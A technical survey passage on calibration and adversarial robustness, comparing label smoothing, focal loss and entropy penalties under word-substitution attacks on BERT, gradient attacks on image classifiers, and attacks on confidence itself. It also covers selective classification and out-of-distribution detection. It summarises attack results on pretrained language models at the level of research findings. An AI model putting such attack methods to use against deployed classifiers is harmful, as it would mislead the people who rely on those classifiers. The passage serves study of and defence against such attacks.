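Smoothing lowered the success rate in every case and left accuracy on clean texts almost unchanged. But TextFooler still succeeded on more than three quarters of the texts in every dataset, and on SNLI smoothing made almost no difference to TextFooler or BAE. Smoothing did not always help with other models and data. With ALBERT, another relative of BERT, smoothing raised BAE's success on SST-2 from 60% to 65%. On a second set of film reviews, it made little difference to TextFooler or BAE.

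Label smoothing reduced attack success less when the model was trained on a different domain from the one it was attacked on. For BERT trained on SST-2 and attacked on Yelp, it cut SemAttack's success rate from 95.8% to 68.2%, about half the reduction for a model trained on Yelp. TextFooler's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%.

### Lower confidence by construction

Smoothed models were also less confident in the wrong answers that the attacks produced. Much of this follows from the training target. At α = 0.45, the target for the correct class is 77.5% with two classes, 70% with three and 66.3% with four. The table compares these targets with BERT's average confidence on successfully attacked texts, without and with smoothing.

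| Dataset | Target with smoothing | TextFooler | SemAttack | Added gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.5 | 78.4 → 63.6 | 80.1 → 64.6 | 98.8 → 76.4 |
| Yelp | 77.5 | 64.9 → 55.4 | 74.5 → 60.2 | 99.2 → 76.5 |
| AG News | 66.3 | 59.0 → 42.5 | 62.3 → 45.0 | 95.4 → 63.3 |
| SNLI | 70.0 | 68.3 → 52.6 | 75.4 → 58.0 | 60.0 → 37.3 |

The last column shows that, on the first three datasets, the added gradient attack made ordinary BERT at least 95% confident in its wrong answers. The attack made smoothed BERT almost exactly as confident in its wrong answers as it had been trained to be in right ones, so its confidence, though lower than ordinary BERT's, did not help identify errors on these texts.

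Confidence was lower under TextFooler, probably because the attack stops as soon as the answer changes, when the wrong class is only just ahead. Temperature scaling could have had a similar effect. Dividing the logits by about 2.3 lowers a confidence of 78.4% to 63.6%, and lowers a confidence of 99% on a clean input to 88%. Smoothing at this strength trains the model to be only 77.5% confident on that clean input.

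A penalty this strong should make the model badly underconfident on clean texts. Smoothed BERT classified 92% of SST-2 and 95% of AG News correctly. If its average confidence was close to the target, it was underconfident by about 15 points on SST-2 and 28 on AG News. Yang and colleagues did not report calibration error on clean or attacked texts.

Their figures are nevertheless enough to estimate BERT's overconfidence on SST-2 under TextFooler. Without smoothing, the attack left about 3% of all answers correct. The model's average confidence was at least 75%, even assuming the lowest possible confidence on every text the attack did not flip, so it was overconfident by at least 72 points. With smoothing, accuracy was about 10% and the model was overconfident by between 51 and 60 points. Smoothing therefore reduced the calibration error substantially, but the confidence scores were still far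 too high to be useful estimates of accuracy.

A weaker penalty sometimes resisted attacks nearly as well. On AG News, α = 0.1 cut TextFooler's success rate from 88.3% to 78.4%, most of the reduction achieved with α = 0.45. The training target at α = 0.1 was 92.5%, close to the model's accuracy, so calibration on clean inputs probably suffered little. However, confidence on the successful attacks fell by only 4 points. On SST-2, the same α cut TextFooler's success rate by only 2 points.

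### Fewer weaknesses, or a harder search?

Smoothing helped most against attacks that use gradients. On Yelp, it cut the success rate of SemAttack, which uses them, by 57 percentage points, and that of TextFooler, which does not, by 6. Smoothing may make gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the model's weaknesses. The Yelp results support this explanation, since TextFooler's word swaps still caused the smoothed model to misclassify 93% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. A successful change therefore probably existed in most cases where SemAttack failed. However, the two attacks allow different substitutions, so the comparison is not conclusive.

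Researchers had gone through the same argument with images. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that several forms of smoothing made image classifiers more robust, at no extra cost in training time. They showed that smoothing amounts to adding a penalty on the gaps between logits. For standard smoothing, the loss is

L = −log p_y + (α/K) Σ_k (z_y − z_k)

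where z_y is the logit of the correct class. They argued that this also reduces the gradient of the gaps with respect to the input, so a small change to the image moves the logits less.

That argument considers only one of the two quantities that determine robustness. If the logits respond roughly linearly to the input, the smallest change that flips an answer is the logit gap divided by the size of that gap's gradient. Label smoothing shrinks both. If it halves both, the attacker needs as large a change as before, just as if all the logits had been divided by a temperature of 2. Smoothing makes the model more robust only if it shrinks the gradient by a larger factor than the gap.

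Goibert and Dohmatob's results were modest on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard label smoothing kept between 25% and 39% accuracy, depending on α, against a one-step attack with a small change limit. With a limit four times as large, accuracy was 10% to 12%, about the same as guessing. They acknowledge in a footnote that running one of their stronger attacks for longer would have broken some of the models.

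Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, ran a much harder test of the effect. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the value that gave the highest accuracy under a standard attack that follows the gradient in many small steps. They compared it with a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The table gives accuracy in percent.

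| Attack | Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 86.8 |
| Standard gradient attack, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| Repeated attempts aimed at different classes | 25.0 | 50.3 |
| Automatically chosen step sizes | 6.9 | 49.4 |
| Repeated attempts from varied starting points | 0.2 | 49.1 |
| Images made to fool an ordinary network | 8.2 | 85.2 |

The smoothed network kept 74.8% accuracy under the standard attack, which reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. But its accuracy collapsed when the attacker started the search from better places, while the adversarially trained network lost only about 2 points. The last row is the strongest evidence that smoothing had only hidden the network's weaknesses from one kind of search. These images came from an attack on an ordinary network that didn't use the smoothed network's gradients, yet they fooled the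 smoothed network more than nine times in ten, so the two networks had largely the same weaknesses.

The effect of step size supports the same conclusion. When Fu and colleagues doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20 and halved their size, the smoothed network's accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. A finer search should normally work at least as well as a coarse one, as it did against adversarial training. Here the smaller steps seem to have left the attack stuck. The gradient's size can't be the cause, because this attack uses only the sign of each component. Fu and colleagues did not find out why smoothing changes the gradient's direction.

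Their best setting, α = 0.9, would also calibrate very poorly. With ten classes, it makes the training target for the correct class only 19%. A network that matched that target while classifying 95% of clean images correctly would be underconfident by about 76 percentage points.

Adding label smoothing to adversarial training, a stronger defence, did not help either in at least one setting. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained on extra images with uncertain labels from another classifier. It reports that smoothing these labels reduced robustness, with no clear relation between the reduction and the strength of the smoothing.

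The gains from smoothing may be more real on text than on images. TextFooler and BAE use no gradients, and smoothing still cut their success rates on AG News by 11 to 12 points. A good test would be to run the smoothed model on texts that had fooled ordinary BERT, as Fu and colleagues did with images.

### Typing errors and rephrased questions

Yang and colleagues tested only word substitutions and left changes to characters and whole sentences to future work. Their results are a poor guide to accidental noise such as typing errors. If label smoothing works partly by obstructing an attacker's search for damaging substitutions, that part of the benefit disappears when the errors are accidental. A random typing error is more like a corruption in a photograph, so smoothing would help against it only by lowering confidence.

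The same reasoning applies when a user happens to phrase a question in an unusual way. As in new domains, lower confidence should help calibration most where the noise makes the model much less accurate.

### Focal loss under attack

Focal loss is less likely than label smoothing to affect robustness, because it sets no cap on confidence. *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small network that separates two lines of points. With cross-entropy, the boundary lay too close to some of the points, and further training only made confidence change more sharply across it. Focal loss gave a wider band of low confidence around the boundary, but the boundary was still badly placed.

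To change the model's answer, an attacker only needs to cross the decision boundary, however low the model's confidence is there. Gao and colleagues found that tiny changes to CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy to zero with both cross-entropy and focal loss. They measured only accuracy, so the wider band of low confidence could still have made the network less sure of its wrong answers, but only if the attacker stopped just past the boundary.

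One proposal adds a term to focal loss that penalises high confidence, so that the loss reaches its minimum at a finite logit gap. Under a 40-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained this way kept 51% accuracy, against 0.1% with cross-entropy. This result needs checking with images made to fool an ordinary network, given what Fu and colleagues found with label smoothing, which also gives the loss a finite minimum. The network's accuracy was also 91% under the weakest attack but only 76% on unattacked test images. An attack should not raise accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different sets of images.

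Focal weighting can also focus adversarial training on the attacked images that a network still gets wrong. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, an AI agent designed a training loss that does this. The loss helped on harder problems with many classes but made training unstable on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits. This result concerns robustness and doesn't show whether the confidence scores improved.

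### Smoothing easily attacked examples more

Attacks can also be a tool for improving calibration. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorted clean test images into ten equal groups by how much each had to be altered to change a network's answer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident on the images easiest to attack, and its calibration error was close to zero on the hardest. The trend was the same on ImageNet, except that the network was fairly well calibrated on the most easily attacked group.

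An image that is easy to attack lies close to a boundary between classes, so a sensible model would be unsure about it. Uniform smoothing lowers the target equally for these images and for the ones far from any boundary. Qin and colleagues' method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), gives each group its own strength:

1. Attack an ordinary network to find the distance for every training and held-out image, and sort both sets into ten groups.
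2. Start with one-hot labels, so that the target t_r for the correct class is 1 in every group r.
3. After each pass through the training data, compare confidence with accuracy in each held-out group and update the target for the matching training group.
4. Convert the new target into a smoothing strength and continue training.

The update is

t_r,new = t_r − η × (confidence_r − accuracy_r)

where η sets the speed of adjustment, and the method keeps t_r between 1/K and 1. The smoothing strength is then α_r = (1 − t_r) × K/(K − 1). Suppose η is 0.1 and a group has 90% confidence but 80% accuracy. Its target falls by one percentage point. If the group later becomes underconfident, the target rises again.

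AdaFocal adjusts focal loss in a similar way but groups predictions by confidence. Qin and colleagues did not sort training images by confidence because a network that has fitted its training data is almost 100% confident on all of them. The distance to a successful attack still separates easy images from hard ones, which addresses Wang and colleagues' complaint that uniform penalties correct average confidence without adjusting it for each example.

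Qin and colleagues tested the method on corrupted images. The table gives average ECE in percent over all the types of corruption.

| Test images | Cross-entropy | Uniform smoothing | AR-AdaLS | Ensemble of five ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 16.7 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 10.7 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |

AR-AdaLS clearly beat uniform smoothing on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-10-C it matched an ensemble that needs five times the computation per prediction. Nearly all of the gain comes from grouping the images. When Qin and colleagues used the same update rule with all the images in one group, ECE was 9.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 8.0% on ImageNet-C, little better than with a fixed α.

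AR-AdaLS compares less favourably with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE was 18.2% with cross-entropy, 16.3% with uniform smoothing, 14.0% with temperature scaling and 14.2% with AR-AdaLS, so attacking every training image brought no advantage over fitting a single temperature. A version that needs more computation, because it keeps attacking the network throughout training to update the distances, reached 13.2%. Despite its name, the method defends against overconfidence on corrupted images, and these experiments did not measure its calibration on attacked images.

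### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker can do harm by changing a model's confidence, even if its answer stays the same. For example, if a clinic's software refers every low-confidence scan to a doctor, an attacker can lower its confidence to overload the doctor with easy cases, or raise it so that the software decides cases it should have referred. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images to change a classifier's confidence without changing its top answer.

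One attack lowers confidence on every image, another raises it on every image, and a third pushes it to random levels. The most damaging attack uses the true labels to lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. The table gives average confidence and ECE, both in percent, on CIFAR-100 for attacks that use only the model's outputs. Accuracy was 88.1% for the ResNet-50 and 93.5% for the vision transformer.

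| Attack | ResNet-50, confidence | ResNet-50, ECE | Transformer, confidence | Transformer, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 5.2 | 88.2 | 6.4 |
| Raise all | 99.6 | 12.4 | 97.4 | 4.3 |
| Lower all | 46.5 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 57.2 |
| Random levels | 51.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 54.9 |
| Lower right answers, raise wrong ones | 50.2 | 60.6 | 43.1 | 61.6 |

Raising confidence did little damage to calibration, because an accurate model can be only slightly overconfident on average. If 88% of answers are right, even complete certainty gives an ECE of only 12%. The transformer started out underconfident, so the attack that raised its confidence improved its calibration. Lowering confidence can do far more harm, because it can leave the model with low confidence in every answer it gets right.

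Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues took images on which the ResNet-50 was about 90% confident and counted how many times the attacker had to query the model to move confidence by about 10 points. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For the transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. Part of the difference comes from the probability scale. In log-odds, confidence moves by 0.8 when it goes from 90% to 80% and by 2.4 when it goes from 90% to 99%. The two directions are closer to equal when starting from 80%, where the ResNet-50 needed 6.5 queries to lower confidence and 9.8 to raise it.

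These attacks are hard to notice because the answers don't change. On CIFAR-100, one detector of attacked images had an AUROC of 90% for attacks that changed the answer but only 54%, close to guessing, for attacks that lowered confidence. Another detector still reached 90% for the attacks that lowered confidence.

Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties guard against overconfidence, which is the less serious danger here. They could even make confidence fall further under attack. Suppose an attacker can halve the logit gap behind a correct answer. With two classes, an ordinary network's confidence falls from 99% to 91%, a drop of 8 points. If training with one of these methods has already lowered confidence in the same answer to 91%, the attack lowers it to 76%, a drop of 15 points. This assumes that the attacker can shrink both gaps by the same proportion, which might not hold if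 the method changes the network's features.

Obadinma and colleagues' main comparison of defences left out all three losses but included DCA, a related training penalty on the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 under the most damaging attack.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0 | 3.4 | 64.3 |
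| DCA | 86.6 | 4.9 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0 | 3.5 | 43.1 |
| Altering outputs to mislead the attacker | 88.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0 | 5.1 | 21.8 |

Temperature scaling and DCA gave good calibration on clean images but essentially no protection against the attack. DCA's failure shows that penalizing miscalibration during training does not necessarily help. These results do not settle how label smoothing would do, since it might obstruct the attacker's search as it does in ordinary attacks. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

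Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, had the lowest error of these defences. It raises low confidences into a narrow, high range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier is normally confident and that a low score may result from an attack. This is the opposite of focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties, which lower confidence. It also relies on accuracy staying high. On heavily corrupted images or in an unfamiliar domain, a low score is often justified, and raising it would add to the overconfidence that the three losses are meant to reduce.

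## Whether errors and unfamiliar inputs can still be told apart

If a clinic lets software diagnose the high-confidence cases, wrong answers must get lower confidence than right ones. A well-calibrated classifier can fail at this, because calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. Suppose two classifiers each read 1,000 scans and get 900 right. The first gives 600 scans 99% confidence, with 6 mistakes, and the other 400 scans 76.5%, with 94 mistakes. The second gives 500 scans 98% confidence, with 10 mistakes, and the other 500 scans 82%, with 90 mistakes. Both have an ECE of zero. If the clinic tolerates errors in at most 1% of automatic diagnoses, it can leave 600 scans to the first classifier and none to the second.

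Researchers call this use of confidence selective classification. The classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes everything else to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = accepted answers / all inputs

risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so fitting a temperature afterwards can do little to improve it.

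### Confident mistakes under label smoothing

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to classify every pixel in the Cityscapes street scenes as road, pavement, car and so on. For each network they varied only the smoothing strength α.

Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when every answer was accepted. But as coverage (the share of answers accepted) fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the ordinary ones, and a larger α widened the gap. At a target of 1% risk on ImageNet, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage. In one street scene, both kinds of network mistook part of the pavement for road, but the ordinary one was unsure about those pixels while the smoothed one was extremely confident.

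Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers use it without mentioning it. Earlier surveys of public ImageNet classifiers found that many accurate ones were surprisingly bad at assigning lower confidence to errors than to correct predictions. Xia and colleagues noticed that many of these classifiers had been trained with label smoothing, but their training recipes also differed in other ways, so the surveys alone could not have identified the cause.

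The damage was greater when the test data included shifted images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and had each network accept only the 10% of images on which it was most confident. The table shows what each network accepted.

| Network and loss | Sketches accepted | Errors on accepted photographs | Errors on accepted sketches | Overall risk |
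|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 1,148 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |
| Transformer, cross-entropy | 559 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Transformer, α = 0.1 | 859 | 1.9% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Transformer, α = 0.3 | 1,470 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 6.0% |

At α = 0.1, a common setting, label smoothing nearly tripled the ResNet's risk and doubled the transformer's. The smoothed networks accepted more sketches and misclassified a larger share of those they accepted. Label smoothing often lowers ECE on shifted images, but it made these networks' most confident answers less reliable.

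### Why smoothing disturbs the order

Label smoothing would preserve the order of confidences if the network fitted its smoothed targets perfectly. A class with true probability q would then get an output of (1 − α)q + α/K, where α is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, true probabilities of 95% and 40% would become 85.5% and 36.0%. The order can change when the network fits some inputs better than others.

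Xia and colleagues traced it to the gradients. Let q_k be the true probability of class k for a given input. Averaged over the possible labels, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − q_k. With smoothing it is p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/K. Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of smoothing alone:

α(q_k − 1/K)

For the class that the network ranks first, q_k is the chance that the prediction is right, or 1 − P_error. Compared with cross-entropy, smoothing therefore pushes the largest logit down by

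α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

Suppose K = 1,000, α = 0.1, and the network is equally confident in two predictions, which have a 5% and a 60% chance of error. Label smoothing's extra downward push is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.001) = 0.0949 on the first and 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.001) = 0.0399 on the second. The push is 2.4 times as strong on the prediction that is more likely to be correct, so the other tends to move ahead of it in the ranking.

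Results on test images fit this account. Among predictions with the same confidence, networks trained with label smoothing had larger top logits on wrong answers than on right ones. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the top logits for right and wrong answers were about the same size.

This explanation is less complete for small datasets. Each training image has one label, so the extra push is 0.0999 if the network currently classifies it correctly and −0.0001 if it does not. Once a network has fitted all its training images, as often happens on CIFAR, every image gets the same push. The difference must then arise earlier in training or come from something else that smoothing does to the network's features.

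### Repairing the order with logit normalisation

If smoothing leaves a trace of likely errors in the size of the top logit, a different score might recover it. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva introduced in 2024, replaces confidence with

score = z_max / (Σ_k |z_k|^r)^(1/r)

after subtracting the average logit from every z_k. One chooses the exponent r on held-out data. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 and kept the one with the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve.

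Suppose a smoothed network with 1,000 classes gives its two leading classes logits of 10 and 8 for one image and 12 and 10 for another, with all other logits near zero. Ordinary confidence is 85% for the first image and 88% for the second, so the second ranks higher. With r = 5, the normalised score is 0.945 for the first and 0.935 for the second, which reverses the order. The gap between the leading logits is 2 for both images, but it is smaller relative to the second image's larger logits. Normalisation therefore lowers the scores of predictions with unusually large top logits, which are more often wrong in a smoothed network.

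On ImageNet and Cityscapes, normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones at low coverage and preserved the smoothed networks' slightly better accuracy at full coverage. It barely helped the ordinary networks, whose top logits carry little extra information about errors. Xia and colleagues strongly recommend it for selective classification with smoothed networks.

However, the repair needs held-out data, so a smoothed network loses one of its advantages over temperature scaling. The new score is also not a probability. In the example, 0.945 does not mean that the answer has a 94.5% chance of being right, so a user who needs calibrated confidence has to convert the score.

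### Text and tabular data

In an appendix, Xia and colleagues tested label smoothing on IMDB film reviews, using an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order. They set α to 0.6, which makes the training target 70% when there are two classes. The smoothed network made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident answers, and its area under the risk-coverage curve was larger. Two tabular tasks, on bank marketing and online shopping, showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, at similar accuracy.

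These tests are small, and α = 0.6 is far above the usual strength. Xia and colleagues also warn that their classifiers on tabular data made too few errors for a precise curve. The film-review result suggests that smoothing can disturb the ranking in text, but it doesn't show how much the ranking would worsen for a pretrained model such as RoBERTa at α = 0.1, the setting that often improved calibration in new domains.

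### Detecting unfamiliar images

Smoothing also makes it harder to recognise inputs that belong to none of the classes. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained 40-layer Wide-ResNets separately on SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a range of smoothing strengths. They measured how well each network separated familiar test images from five unfamiliar sets: handwritten digits, clothing, indoor and outdoor scenes, Tiny-ImageNet, and either SVHN or CIFAR-10, whichever the network had not seen.

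At its best strength, label smoothing improved both ECE and accuracy. But detection got worse at every smoothing strength α, and more so at larger values. Lee and Cheon plot the AUROC without printing the values. For the networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10, the curves drop sharply once α passes the value with the lowest ECE. Tuning α for calibration therefore avoids the largest losses in detection, but not all of them.

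They offer two explanations. The first compares smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains a network on extra images from outside its classes, with equal probabilities for every class as the target. Smoothing adds a term of the same form to the loss but applies it to familiar images, so it moves the network's outputs on those images towards the equal probabilities that ought to mark unfamiliar ones. This cannot fully explain the effect at low strengths. At α = 0.001, about the weakest setting they tried, the target for the correct class in a ten-class problem is still 99.91%, far from the 10% that equal probabilities would give.

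Their second explanation treats smoothing as a case of distillation, in which a student network learns from the output probabilities of a teacher. A smoothed network behaves like the student of a teacher that gives every familiar image equal probabilities for all classes, and so has learned nothing about which images are familiar. If this is right, a teacher that detects unfamiliar images well should produce students that do too. To test this, Lee and Cheon used outlier exposure to improve a teacher's detection, then trained students on its outputs for familiar images only. On four of the five unfamiliar sets, the students' AUROC came within 1.5 points of the teacher's. On the fifth, handwritten digits, it was 91.0% for a student of the same design and 93.3% for a smaller DenseNet, compared with 84.3% for the teacher.

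Softer targets do not damage detection by themselves. On CIFAR-100, a student trained on a teacher's soft targets was also slightly more accurate than an ordinary network and had a lower ECE (10.6% against 12.1%). Detection seems to depend on how the target divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. A good teacher assigns more of it to similar classes, while label smoothing divides it equally.

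Label smoothing divides probability equally among the wrong classes, which also explains the tight, evenly spaced clusters that Müller and colleagues found in smoothed networks. One plot compared two breeds of poodle with the tench, a fish. A network trained without smoothing placed the images along a continuous range, and their positions showed how much each poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing removed almost all of this information.

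This loss of information was large enough to affect other networks trained on a smoothed network's outputs. Müller and colleagues trained two teacher networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student network on each teacher's outputs. The teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. The smoothed teacher had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%, because the smoothed teacher's outputs contained less information about how the digits resemble one another.

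Guo and colleagues later confirmed the pattern when they compared cross-entropy with label smoothing. On both CIFAR datasets, smoothing reduced the spread of each class's features relative to the distance between classes. When clusters were equally tight under both losses, smoothing also left the classes more evenly spaced. This probably makes it harder for a detector to distinguish an unfamiliar image that lands near a cluster from a member of that cluster. Some variation within each class remains, however. Müller and colleagues found that test images spread further from their clusters than training images did and covered the full range of confidence, which is why the network could still be well calibrated.

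### Do focal loss and the entropy penalty share the fault?

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether label smoothing, focal loss and several other methods that improve calibration also make confidence better at picking out errors. They found that most of the methods had no benefit or made it worse. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, in percent and averaged over three runs.

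| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.76 | 81.89 | 90.70 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 93.24 | 85.30 | 91.86 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 | 84.45 | 92.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.02 | 86.01 | 91.32 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.00 | 82.85 | 84.22 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 87.75 | 86.76 | 86.89 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 | 85.32 | 85.62 |

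Label smoothing made results 6 to 9 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 2 points worse on CIFAR-100. Focal loss never made them more than 1.4 points worse, and it cut the ECE of the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 1.6%. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a longer study by the same group. There, focal loss was half a point better than cross-entropy in one of six comparisons and less than a point worse in the others. Focal loss did not help overall, but these differences are too small to call it harmful.

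Zhu and colleagues also set the threshold so that 95% of right answers passed, then measured the share of errors that passed with them. On CIFAR-10, the share with label smoothing was within 2 percentage points of the cross-entropy result for all four networks, and slightly lower for two of them. A user who accepts nearly every answer would therefore hardly notice the smoothing. It harms users who accept only the most confident answers, as on ImageNet. For the ResNet-110, the average risk over all levels of coverage was 1.0% with cross-entropy, 1.1% with focal loss and 2.5% with label smoothing.

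Temperature scaling also slightly worsens the ranking of images by confidence. With more than two classes, dividing the logits can change which of two images has the higher confidence, because the less likely classes gain weight. In the 2024 study, a temperature fitted on held-out data lowered the AUROC by 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than a point on CIFAR-100. Recalibrated cross-entropy and focal loss therefore rank errors about equally well, and both do better than label smoothing.

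The gradient argument helps explain why the losses differ, although Xia and colleagues applied it only to smoothing. The table shows how much more each loss pushes down the top logit than cross-entropy does, for a two-class prediction at 90% or 60% confidence. A negative number means the loss pushes it down less. To improve the ranking, a loss should push down harder on wrong predictions than on correct ones.

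| Loss | 90%, right | 90%, wrong | 60%, right | 60%, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.32 | −0.23 |

Label smoothing favours wrong predictions at every level of confidence. The entropy penalty depends only on the network's probabilities, so it treats right and wrong predictions alike. Focal loss gives hard examples slightly more weight than cross-entropy does, so it works against confident mistakes, but below about 83% confidence it favours wrong predictions, as label smoothing does. These opposing effects could roughly cancel, which would fit the small declines seen with focal loss in the experiments. However, the calculation describes only single training steps, so it cannot predict where a network ends up.

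Neither study by Zhu's group included an entropy penalty. The only direct evidence is Singh and colleagues' comparison on one network, in which the penalty barely changed the AUROC for detecting errors. That agrees with the calculation, but it is weak evidence for a general claim.

### Errors and unfamiliar inputs call for different rules

Focal loss brought no gain in detecting errors, yet it often helped to detect unfamiliar images in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible, because the best rule for rejecting likely errors differs from the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Zhu and colleagues set out both. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, a classifier should answer when

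max_k P(class k | input) ≥ 1 − c

So if a rejection costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the classifier should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. To reject unfamiliar inputs, it should instead accept an input when

P(input | familiar) / P(input | unfamiliar) > (1 − π)/π

where π is the share of inputs that are familiar. This rule asks how common such an input is among familiar data and takes no account of how clearly it belongs to one class.

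A hypothetical classifier tells cats from horses by weight alone. A goat weighs more than any cat and less than nearly any horse, so the classifier's confidence is low and either rule could reject the goat. An elephant is heavier than any horse, so the classifier is almost certain that it is a horse, and only the second rule can catch the mistake. A very small horse might be hard to classify even though horses are familiar, and the first rule is designed for such cases.

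Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can make errors harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues tested LogitNorm, which improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs by normalising the logits during training. With a ResNet-110, it reduced the AUROC for detecting errors from 84.9% to 79.6%. The energy score, also a popular detector, reduced it to 76.8%. Success at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar is therefore little evidence that a network's wrong answers on ordinary inputs can be told apart from its right ones. Label smoothing is unusual in doing badly at both tasks.

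Recent work has done little to settle how focal loss compares on unfamiliar data. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) compares cross-entropy with losses that learn distances between images or optimise their ranking, but excludes comparisons among variants of cross-entropy, including focal loss. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* derives a training loss from the risk in selective classification, concentrating on low-confidence predictions, and reports better calibration than most existing losses designed to improve it.

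### Improving calibration and ranking together

Good calibration does not have to worsen ranking. Zhu and colleagues explain this by splitting the error of predicted probabilities into parts. Calibration loss measures how far the stated confidence is from the accuracy at that confidence. Grouping loss measures how much inputs with the same confidence differ in their true chance of being classified correctly. Suppose a two-class network gives every image 80% confidence, but has a 95% chance of being right on half the images and a 65% chance on the other half. Its calibration loss is zero, but its grouping loss raises its Brier score from a possible 0.275 to 0.32. Lowering confidence across the board can reduce only calibration loss, and label smoothing increases grouping loss.

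A related problem occurs in ordinary training. While a ResNet-110 was learning CIFAR-10, its test accuracy kept rising, but the AUROC for errors fell in the last stages. If late training had only inflated the logits, the ranking of predictions would have stayed largely intact, so the drop suggests that some information about likely mistakes was lost. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the network learned to avoid its obvious mistakes, leaving those that are hardest to spot.

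Zhu's group addressed this without penalising confidence. They combined two existing techniques to find flat solutions, meaning weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At each step, the first technique finds the small weight change that would raise the loss most and computes the gradient at the changed weights. The second averages the weights from several late stages of training. For the ResNet-110 on clean CIFAR-10 images, the combination cut ECE from 4.1% to 0.5% and raised the AUROC for errors from 90.8% to 93.8%.

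Training for flat solutions also improved the ranking of errors on corrupted images. Zhu and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10-C, averaging over 15 corruptions and five severities. With ordinary training, the networks separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 79% to 84%, and training for flat solutions added 3 to 5 points for each. The study did not test label smoothing or focal loss on the corrupted images, so the sketches remain the clearest test of how smoothing affects the ranking of errors under shift. There is still no such test for focal loss or the entropy penalty.
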